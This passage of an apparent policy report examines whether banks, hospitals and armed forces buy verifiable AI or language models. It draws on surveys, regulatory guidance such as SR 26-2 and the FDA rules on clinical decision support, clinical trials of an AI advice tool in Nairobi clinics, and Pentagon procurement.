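A British survey gives a better idea of how much firms trust their agents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents. The table gives shares of those 105 firms, and a firm can appear in more than one row.

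| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the next year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, also don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

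Banks might let an agent make payments if somebody proved that it would stay within safe limits, which would create an opportunity for verifiable AI. But they might also be waiting for a longer track record, fewer errors or clearer rules about liability, none of which requires a proof. These figures cover what firms have bought or plan to do, so they don't show what would persuade the other 91% to go further.

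The 46% whose agents act within predefined rules may be the best sign of demand for controls around language models. But the survey doesn't show how many of these firms enforce the rules with ordinary software and how many just put them in the agent's prompt, which doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

In the previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of 118 firms were using AI, against 86% of respondents in 2026, but the regulators warn that the two surveys had different respondents and scope. The 2026 survey was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) notes, so firms with little interest in AI may have ignored it. The 2% figures for autonomy in the two surveys aren't comparable, because the 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous and the 2026 figure is the share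 of firms with any broadly autonomous agents.

Generative AI made up 56% of all the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, but this share may overstate its importance. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning especially important to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Even if all of those were older kinds of model, generative AI could still make up 56% of the total. Ten firms also reported 43% of the systems, so the shares depend heavily on what a few large users chose to count.

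The share of highly material systems fell from 16% in 2024, but their number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms took part. Firms have probably added many minor AI tools around the systems they depend on most.

### Trust in vendors

Financial firms increasingly buy those important systems from other companies. Third parties supplied 53% of the highly material systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all systems, up from 33%. Yet only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead.

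Most of these firms accept a vendor's assurances and a contract that probably caps the vendor's liability, which is some evidence against the view that regulated buyers will pay for proof.

About a third of firms (34%) said limited transparency was a major constraint on buying third-party AI, and 54% had difficulty applying model risk management to vendors' models. Model risk management is the validation, documentation and monitoring that banks apply to their quantitative models. A vendor that let a bank inspect its system properly would therefore solve a real problem, but the bank might be satisfied with better documents and permission to run its own tests.

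The Bank of England (2026) heard similar complaints at industry roundtables in February. Firms said that traditional validation would be unsustainable for generative AI and agents, and that cautious risk departments might delay adoption. Several participants wanted the Bank to bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI providers. They were asking for an easier way to buy this technology, not for a different one. Some also warned that changing providers could get harder as agents spread through a firm's main processes. If so, banks will find it harder to drop a developer whose models start making more errors.

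Firms also don't always have the controls that would make it sensible to accept errors. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported tests for data leaks and periodic reviews.

How much assurance one bank buys can also affect other firms. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warns that more sophisticated agents have increased cyber and operational risks, and that common technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more closely. Banks won't count other firms' losses when deciding how much to spend on assurance, so supervisors have a reason to want more of it than banks will choose to buy.

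The government has given regulators oversight of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical providers. Wraight notes that banks must still check these companies themselves. The new oversight concerns the resilience of their services, so it gives a bank little evidence that a particular model's answers are right.

Proofs about one trading program may not prevent problems that arise when many programs interact. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton business school in which trading programs came to manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to each other, without communicating. A bank could prove that its own program never exceeds a trading limit and still contribute to this result. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover the behaviour of the whole market, including competitors' programs.

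### How supervision changes the cost

Supervision can raise or lower the cost of a design, regardless of its error rate. Since 2011, the main US guidance on model risk had been a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

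SR 26-2 describes how a bank should manage a model throughout its life. The bank tests the model during development, and independent experts then examine its assumptions and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. After that, the bank monitors the model for signs that it has stopped working well. It also keeps records of the models it uses and their limitations.

The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The table applies this definition and its exclusions to the designs in earlier sections. The last two rows are less certain because the guidance doesn't discuss the combinations they cover.

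| Design | Does SR 26-2 apply? |
|---|---|
| Fixed payment limit | No |
| Statistical credit scorecard | Yes |
| Opaque model that predicts defaults | Yes |
| Language model or agent | No |
| Language model with fixed rules as checks | Probably not |
| Agent inside a gatekeeper that estimates probabilities | Probably to the gatekeeper's estimates, but not to the agent |

Whether the guidance covers a system therefore has little to do with how well people can analyse it. The guidance excludes both a simple payment limit and a language model, but it covers a readable scorecard. The gatekeeper could even need more validation than the agent it controls, although engineers built it for people to inspect.

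A purely logical system might avoid this. SR 11-7's definition of a model included methods based on mathematical theories, but the new definition leaves out the word "mathematical". A program that proves a payment follows the bank's written rules, without estimating anything, would probably not count as a model.

The cost of validation per request depends on how often the bank uses the system. Suppose that validating and monitoring the invented bank's assurable system costs $300,000 a year. Over a million requests, that adds 30 cents to each one. If the language model has no matching cost, the loss per error at which the assurable system becomes the better purchase rises only slightly, from about $6,440 to about $6,600. But if the bank handles only 10,000 such requests a year, validation and monitoring cost $30 per request, more than the $20 that each request is worth.

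In practice, a bank will still pay some of these costs if it uses the language model. The footnote leaves the choice of controls for excluded systems to the bank's own risk management, so a careful bank may validate its language models anyway. It may even spend more on them, because its staff have no agreed standard for how much validation is enough. The guidance also isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

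This may change, because the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, which could lead to guidance that covers language models. Readable and logical systems would gain a clear advantage if the agencies required banks to explain each output, but language models could keep their current advantage if good test results were enough.

When assessing an opaque model's theory is impractical, SR 26-2 already lets validators of models within its scope use tools that help interpret the model or compare it with others. A readable model is still easier to validate, but a bank doesn't have to choose one.

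Britain's model risk principles for banks are technology-agnostic, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*, so unlike SR 26-2, they don't treat language models as a separate category. This should favour designs that are easy to validate, but the British figures on agents and vendors suggest that any such advantage hasn't stopped firms from adopting generative AI widely.

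The FCA is paying closer attention to how firms use AI. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing programmes. A month later, *Our approach to Agentic AI* set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has found at more than 200 firms. Penalties would make firms that buy AI bear a larger share of the loss from an error. They would help sellers of verifiable AI most if the FCA punished firms for failing to understand their systems, not just for failing to monitor them.

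### Why a lender needs reasons

Lending is the best example of a financial market where readable models have survived. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough, and the reasons given must be the ones that affected the decision.

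A scorecard makes this easy. One method in the regulation's official commentary is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 600.

| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 140 | −40 |
| Card balances | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Age of accounts | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| Income | 190 | 200 | +10 |
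| Total | 600 | 565 | −35 |

The lender can tell the applicant that missed payments were the main reason for the decision and high card balances were the second. Anyone with the scorecard can check the calculation, and the applicant learns what to improve.

With an opaque model, the lender needs a second method to estimate how much each factor mattered. A popular one, SHAP, averages how much the prediction changes when each factor is added, across every possible order of adding them. The result depends on which other applicants the lender uses for comparison and how the method handles related factors, such as income and card balances. Two reasonable choices can therefore produce different reasons for the same refusal, and it may be hard to show which is right.

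The law requires accurate reasons but still doesn't require a readable model, and the commentary lets lenders choose how to find those reasons. Upstart, a US lending platform, has built its business on complex machine learning models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator responsible for the rule, said that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The bureau can change its guidance, but only Congress can remove the basic duty, which is in the statute.

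European law also emphasises the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract of €10 a month. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. A readable model makes such an account easier to give, but the court didn't require firms to use one.

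### Whether readable models are as accurate

Lenders would have a strong reason to abandon scorecards if opaque models predicted defaults much better, but the evidence suggests that the gap can be very small. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO released anonymised data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes, and invited researchers to build an opaque model and explain it. A Duke University team including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin instead built a model that people could read from start to finish, and it was as accurate as the neural networks the team compared it with.

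Rudin argues that this is common when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as missed payments and debts. Neural networks are most useful when they have to find patterns in raw data such as images or text. In lending, people have already done much of that work by choosing what to record. Many defaults also follow a lost job or an illness that no model could have predicted from the application.

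In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 prediction methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several opaque methods did better than logistic regression, the statistical method behind many scorecards. The Duke result is consistent with this, because the Duke team's model was more flexible than ordinary logistic regression. A lender with an old scorecard might therefore gain from replacing it with either an opaque model or a better readable one.

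Even a small difference can matter to a large lender. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans, 3% of that amount defaults each year, and the bank loses half of what defaults. Its annual loss is $150 million. An opaque model that prevents 2% of this loss saves $3 million a year, which could pay for a team to validate and explain the model. A lender with $100 million in loans would save $30,000 a year, so it would probably do better to keep its scorecard.

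### Law or preference

Lenders were buying scorecards, which are simple statistical models, before US law required them to give reasons. Fair Isaac, now FICO, sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, and Congress introduced the requirement in the 1970s. But the alternative at the time was a loan officer's judgment, so lenders' choice of scorecards doesn't show that they would have preferred a readable model to a more accurate opaque one.

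Fraud detection is a better comparison. Card companies began using neural networks to spot suspicious payments in the early 1990s, through a product called Falcon that FICO now sells. Many of the banks that use scorecards for lending also buy Falcon, but they don't have to send a cardholder the specific reasons for every blocked payment. Banks accepted opaque models for this task, where the law required less explanation.

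Fraudsters also keep changing their methods, so a bank gains more from a model that can find unfamiliar patterns. And a mistaken block is easier to correct than a mistaken refusal, because the customer can often confirm the payment within minutes. These differences would favour opaque models for fraud even if the same rules applied to both decisions.

The duty to give reasons probably explains much of why large lenders have kept readable models, while low cost and familiarity may be enough to explain why small ones have. The duty supports such models by making opaque decisions more expensive to defend, without banning or subsidizing any model. Lenders can still use language models for the work around the decision. For example, a bank could use a scorecard to refuse a loan and select the reasons, then use a language model to put those reasons into a polite letter.

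## What hospitals and clinicians adopt

Hospitals, like lenders, accept language models more readily for the paperwork around a decision than for the decision itself. Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems deploy some kind of AI. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey which found that 81% of physicians use it. But neither figure separates software that edits letters from software that chooses drugs.

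An AI's errors can do more harm the more directly it affects patient care. A doctor can correct a false statement in a draft note before signing it, and bad advice does harm only if a clinician acts on it. When AI prescribes by itself, no clinician is in a position to stop an error.

### Drafting notes

An ambient scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to draft a clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. Poon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 US health systems for *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and found that ambient scribing was the only use of AI that all of them had adopted or were working on.

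In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to no scribe. Doctors who had a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits. One product cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, based on clinicians' checks of 12,999 sentences in LLM-written notes. If the hallucinations were spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. These rates are averages over 18 experimental set-ups, and better prompts brought major errors below the rates earlier studies reported for notes written by people.

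Hospitals seem satisfied with fairly light testing of AI scribes. Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts hospital group, first gave a scribe to 20 physicians and looked for safety problems, according to *Mass General Brigham takes ‘clinical trial’ approach to AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital group reported no hallucinations, and about 800 clinicians soon adopted the tool. Even if 1,000 notes had no errors, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of notes contain one. A physician who skims the drafts could also easily miss some errors.

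### Answering clinicians' questions

Hospitals are also buying language models that advise clinicians. In July 2026 Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced that its staff would get an OpenAI system that summarises medical studies and guidelines and cites sources in every answer. Sheba also plans to add its own protocols so that the answers fit how it practises medicine. Its clinicians remain responsible for all final decisions. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) reports that Cedars-Sinai and Mount Sinai, two large US hospital groups, are doing the same with a product called OpenEvidence. The citations meet some of the demand for traceable answers that HASH found at drug companies.

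Some of the best evidence on how often such advice is wrong comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

Penda began with a verifiable design. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its patient records to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. With the help of other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. But Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the rules were too narrow for the variety of patients at a clinic. Clinicians still took incomplete histories and made wrong diagnoses. In 2024 Penda introduced a language model that could comment on any case. Few buyers have tried both kinds of system on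 the same work. Penda wanted the language model because it covered more, even though the rules had worked well.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice, which they did in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these cases. The model hallucinated in 3.4% of them. In one type of mistake, it read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of those the clinician put at least part of it in the final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

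Those numbers look bad until one reads the clinicians' own first notes, which raised safety concerns in 37% of cases.

### The Penda trials

Penda then redesigned the tool, called AI Consult, to check the clinician's work automatically. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must view a red warning before continuing, but can overrule it. If the model misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, so only bad suggestions and false alarms can add harm.

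Korom and colleagues studied about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the study's figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

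OpenAI funded the study, chose the physician raters and helped analyse the results. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. This disagreement makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it shouldn't favour either group, because the raters didn't know who had the tool. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to sell clinics a verifiable alternative, because they would have to define good care in cases where qualified doctors disagree.

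Patients didn't clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later trial measured patients' health more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower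 to 8% higher.

The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI Consult helps patients recover. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but detecting a smaller benefit would have required many more patients. Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Ignored warnings were a bigger problem. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the reviewers thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. By contrast, the worry in the Pakistani trial of flawed advice was that physicians would trust the model too much.

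### Why a clinic may buy a tool that hallucinates

As with the bank and its clerks, the fair comparison is with the same clinicians working without the tool. By Korom and colleagues' figures, AI Consult prevents about one treatment error every 14 visits. The model cost four cents per patient in the later trial, so each prevented error costs about 56 cents. By the buyer's formula, the model is worth its usage fee if an average treatment error costs the clinic more than that.

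The full cost is higher because Penda also had to get clinicians to respond to the warnings. At first they left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the control group, where the warnings were hidden. After coaching, faster software and feedback on each clinician's record, the rate fell to 20%. But patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less each on antibiotics during the trial, which more than covered the model's usage fee.

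The average error may also do very little harm. If preventing an error in one visit out of 14 barely changes how many patients recover, many of the errors must be harmless, at least in the short term. A clinic might still buy the tool for better records, or because it expects a few of the prevented errors to be serious.

This reasoning depends heavily on how many mistakes clinicians make without help. In the review of the first version, the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's notes in 118 cases (8.0%), while harmful advice reached the notes in 67 (4.6%). If the clinicians had made half as many risky mistakes and the tool had removed the same share of them, it would have removed a risk in 4.0% of cases and still added one in 4.6%. These counts don't reflect how serious each risk was, but they suggest that a hospital with excellent doctors has much more reason to care about hallucination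 than a clinic with overstretched staff.

Language models may still beat better-trained staff on some tasks, and they have improved since GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Rwandan study, they outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The study used written cases, however, so the models didn't have to work from rushed or incomplete notes.

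### Letting AI prescribe

Utah has gone further than other places in letting AI make the decision. In January 2026 it authorised Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions without a clinician being involved at the time of renewal. The authorisation covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system couldn't issue initial prescriptions, as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains, so a human had already chosen every drug the AI could renew.

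On 5 October 2026 a second pilot removed that limit for one condition. An AI from Nolla Health can now issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that supervision loosens in stages:

| Patients | What physicians do |
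|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve each prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Review each decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Check a weekly sample |

None of this proves that the AI prescribes correctly. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, Utah could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. A service with 10,000 patients a year could still issue up to 60 wrong prescriptions annually, and that assumes the reviewers catch every mistake in the cases they check.

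Utah can tolerate this uncertainty because the list keeps the damage from each error small. The wrong cream may irritate a patient's skin or do nothing, but that is usually easy to fix. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a blood thinner. In the buyer's formula, supervision gives an estimate of the error rate, e, and the narrow scope limits the damage per error, D.

The list might also provide one small guarantee, because if ordinary software enforces it, no conversation with the AI can end in a prescription for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Engineers could verify that restriction as easily as a bank's payment limit.

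Doctronic's pilot uses similar methods. According to Hooper Lundy, a US law firm, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, the AI passes uncertain cases to a clinician, and the pilot excludes controlled substances and other high-risk drugs. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce lists safety, cost and whether patients get their refills on time among the results it will track.

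Sellers of verifiable AI might hope to charge a premium for systems that act alone in medicine. Utah has let two companies start using such systems for a restricted job, with checks by a physician. Extending this approach is slow because each new type of drug needs its own reviews, but a proof would also need a new specification for each type.

### The FDA's rule for clinical advice

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information, not medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review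 the basis of the software's recommendations independently, so as not to rely mainly on them.

The last condition seems to favour transparent designs. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. A decision tree can show exactly how its logic applied to the individual patient, which the guidance describes as helpful to clinicians.

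But a maker can satisfy these recommendations without a design that anyone can fully analyse. The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe. At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a tool based on a language model may qualify if it lets clinicians review the basis of its advice well enough. A model that quotes the relevant guideline might therefore pass. Its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but a doctor can still check whether the guideline supports the advice.

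Examples from the guidance show how little the design itself matters.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns about interactions between a patient's drugs | Exempt if clinicians can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Not exempt, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one choice is appropriate |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Device, partly because clinicians have too little time to review the basis |
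| Looks for nodules on a scan | Device, because it analyses an image |
| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient | Device, partly because the user isn't a professional |

FDA rules, like the US guidance on banks' models, can put a heavier burden on the design that is easier to verify. The agency would regulate an insulin calculator even if it were a short formula that anyone could check, but it might exempt a language model that advises doctors on long-term back pain.

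The FDA's revised guidance treats single recommendations more leniently. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the 2022 guidance considered software a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The change helps sellers of language models, whose products can now give a direct answer in more cases without going through device regulation.

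The exemption also depends on clinicians actually reviewing the advice. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, especially when rushed, which is why it still regulates urgent uses. Urgent uses may be verifiable AI's best chance in medicine, because a competing language model would have neither a doctor's review nor the exemption.

### What hospitals still refuse

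Some technology chiefs, including those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, still rule out certain uses of AI, according to *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). The use that health systems reject most consistently is letting AI make clinical decisions without a clinician.

In Deloitte's *Health systems look to scale AI beyond the pilot phase*, an interviewee says that when AI judges an image to be normal, a radiologist still has to confirm it. The hospital therefore pays for a human reading of even the scans that are easiest for the AI. It could save a lot if it trusted the AI to clear those scans alone, so there is an unmet demand for reliability. A formal proof couldn't meet that demand, because nobody can write a precise specification of a normal chest X-ray, but much better test results might.

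*Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey of health-system leaders in which 62.5% named misreading data as the top risk when AI works without oversight. Only 12.5% said that fully autonomous AI had given them the most value so far. Every percentage in the report is a multiple of 12.5, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents. HIT Consultant, which gives matching figures, adds that respondents considered autonomous "black box" AI too risky for high-stakes care. Their preferred remedy was validation by human experts, which 75% already relied on, so their concern may not create demand for verifiable designs.

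Poon and colleagues' larger survey gives a more general reason for caution. Health systems mentioned immature tools more often than any other barrier to adoption, with 77% mentioning them and 47% mentioning cost. A tool can be immature because it makes mistakes, but also because it is awkward to use or doesn't fit the hospital's other software.

Many hospitals would struggle to judge the reliability of AI themselves. Pennic reports that fewer than half of health systems have a dedicated data environment for testing it. A hospital without one could find a proof checked by outsiders useful, provided someone could explain to its managers what the proof covered.

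Hospitals sometimes regret buying AI for reasons other than unreliability. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems that are dropping tools because patients ignored them or because Epic, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, made them redundant. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud, which sells AI to hospitals, says pilots are hard to expand because of unpredictable costs and technical complexity. Verifiable products would face these obstacles too. If a hospital's record system already includes an adequate tool, a competitor's verifiability has to justify installing and maintaining a second one.

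## What armed forces and infrastructure operators adopt

Armed forces and infrastructure operators are buying language models for office work, as banks and hospitals are. They ought to have more use for proofs than a bank has, because their mistakes can kill people or black out a city. Infrastructure operators mostly keep the models away from machinery, while the US military is less cautious. Where either group avoids language models, it usually relies on tests, human operators and older software rather than a new kind of verifiable AI.

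### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all develop language models. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so the Pentagon may spend much less than the combined $800 million.

That December the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. The first was a version of Google's Gemini that can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that staff can now compare Gemini's answers with those from ChatGPT and Grok. This check is easy, but it won't catch an error that all three models make.

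GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. CDAO put the total at over 1.6 million in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) gives 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of 3 million. Many of these people may have tried it only once or twice. James Mazol, a senior research official, estimates that about 500,000 use generative AI nearly every day (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Before GenAI.mil, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly through models that military laboratories had built.

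In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official in the same week that Mazol gave the 1.7 million total. Mazol may have used the August total, or the two officials may have counted differently.

The department publicises how many people use the service and how many agents they have built, but these figures don't show how often the answers are wrong. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that he was scared by how quickly AI was spreading, mainly because there may not be enough computing capacity. He wants to match the size of each model to its job to reduce running costs. That might help sellers of small, specialised systems, but they would be competing on cost rather than on whether their systems can be verified.

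### Speed as a purchasing criterion

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed a priority in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vendors must be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and he calls this "a primary procurement criterion". He also wants benchmarks for whether models answer objectively. He doesn't name reliability or verifiability as a main criterion.

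The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow new technology. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department will decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly from how much people use them and how much they help the mission. The second measure could reward reliable systems, but a popular tool that makes subtle mistakes could also keep its funding.

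The 30-day target is difficult to meet for any product whose proof depends on the details of one model, because each new version would need a new proof. A vendor could avoid this by proving properties of a separate program that limits what the model can do. For example, a fixed spending limit that a bank might set for its agents still holds when the agents get a new model. The strategy also requires systems to have replaceable parts, which suits this arrangement. So if the Pentagon does pay for proofs, vendors will probably find it easier to sell it language models limited by a verified program than a different kind of AI.

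In practice the department isn't always so fast. It announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but staff couldn't use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil until the end of August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. A first approval may take longer than later updates. Security testing is mostly meant to find ways to steal data or break in, so a model can pass and still invent a regulation.

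Hegseth's reasoning makes sense for some purchases. Suppose a tool that finds spare parts would save an army $1 million a month but take a year to verify. Verification would be worth the delay only if it prevented more than $12 million in losses. It probably wouldn't for a spare-parts tool, but it easily could for a weapon that might shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### What a government loses when AI fails

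The US government faces much less risk from lawsuits than an airline or a bank. American service members generally can't sue it over injuries they suffer in the course of their service, and the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims from wartime combat. Foreign civilians who are harmed are even less likely to win compensation in court.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also gave military contractors some protection. A contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. A formal proof could help a contractor show that its equipment met the specifications. A company that sells the military a general-purpose chatbot may find this defence harder to use, because nobody wrote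 precise specifications for the chatbot's answers.

In the buyer's formula, s is the share of the loss that the buyer pays, and its legal part is therefore close to zero. But the military still loses its own people and equipment when a system fails, and may lose a battle, so it has a strong reason to care about failures that hurt its own side and a weaker financial reason to care about failures that hurt others.

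A software error in the 1991 Gulf War shows how large those losses can be. A Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, but the value it stored for one tenth was about 0.000000095 seconds too small. After 100 hours of continuous running it had made 3.6 million counts, so its clock was about a third of a second slow. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software searched for the missile in the wrong place.

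This was ordinary software that engineers could have fully analysed. A proof might have exposed the error, but only if its assumptions allowed the system to run for 100 hours. The designers had expected missile batteries to move often and run for a few hours at a time. The case also supports Hegseth's concern about delay, because the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### The rules for weapons

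The Pentagon has stricter rules for autonomous weapons than for office software. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires such weapons to go through "rigorous" verification and realistic tests. They must work against enemies who adapt and keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If a weapon can't do this, it must stop or ask its operator. The people responsible must also be able to audit and explain the technology.

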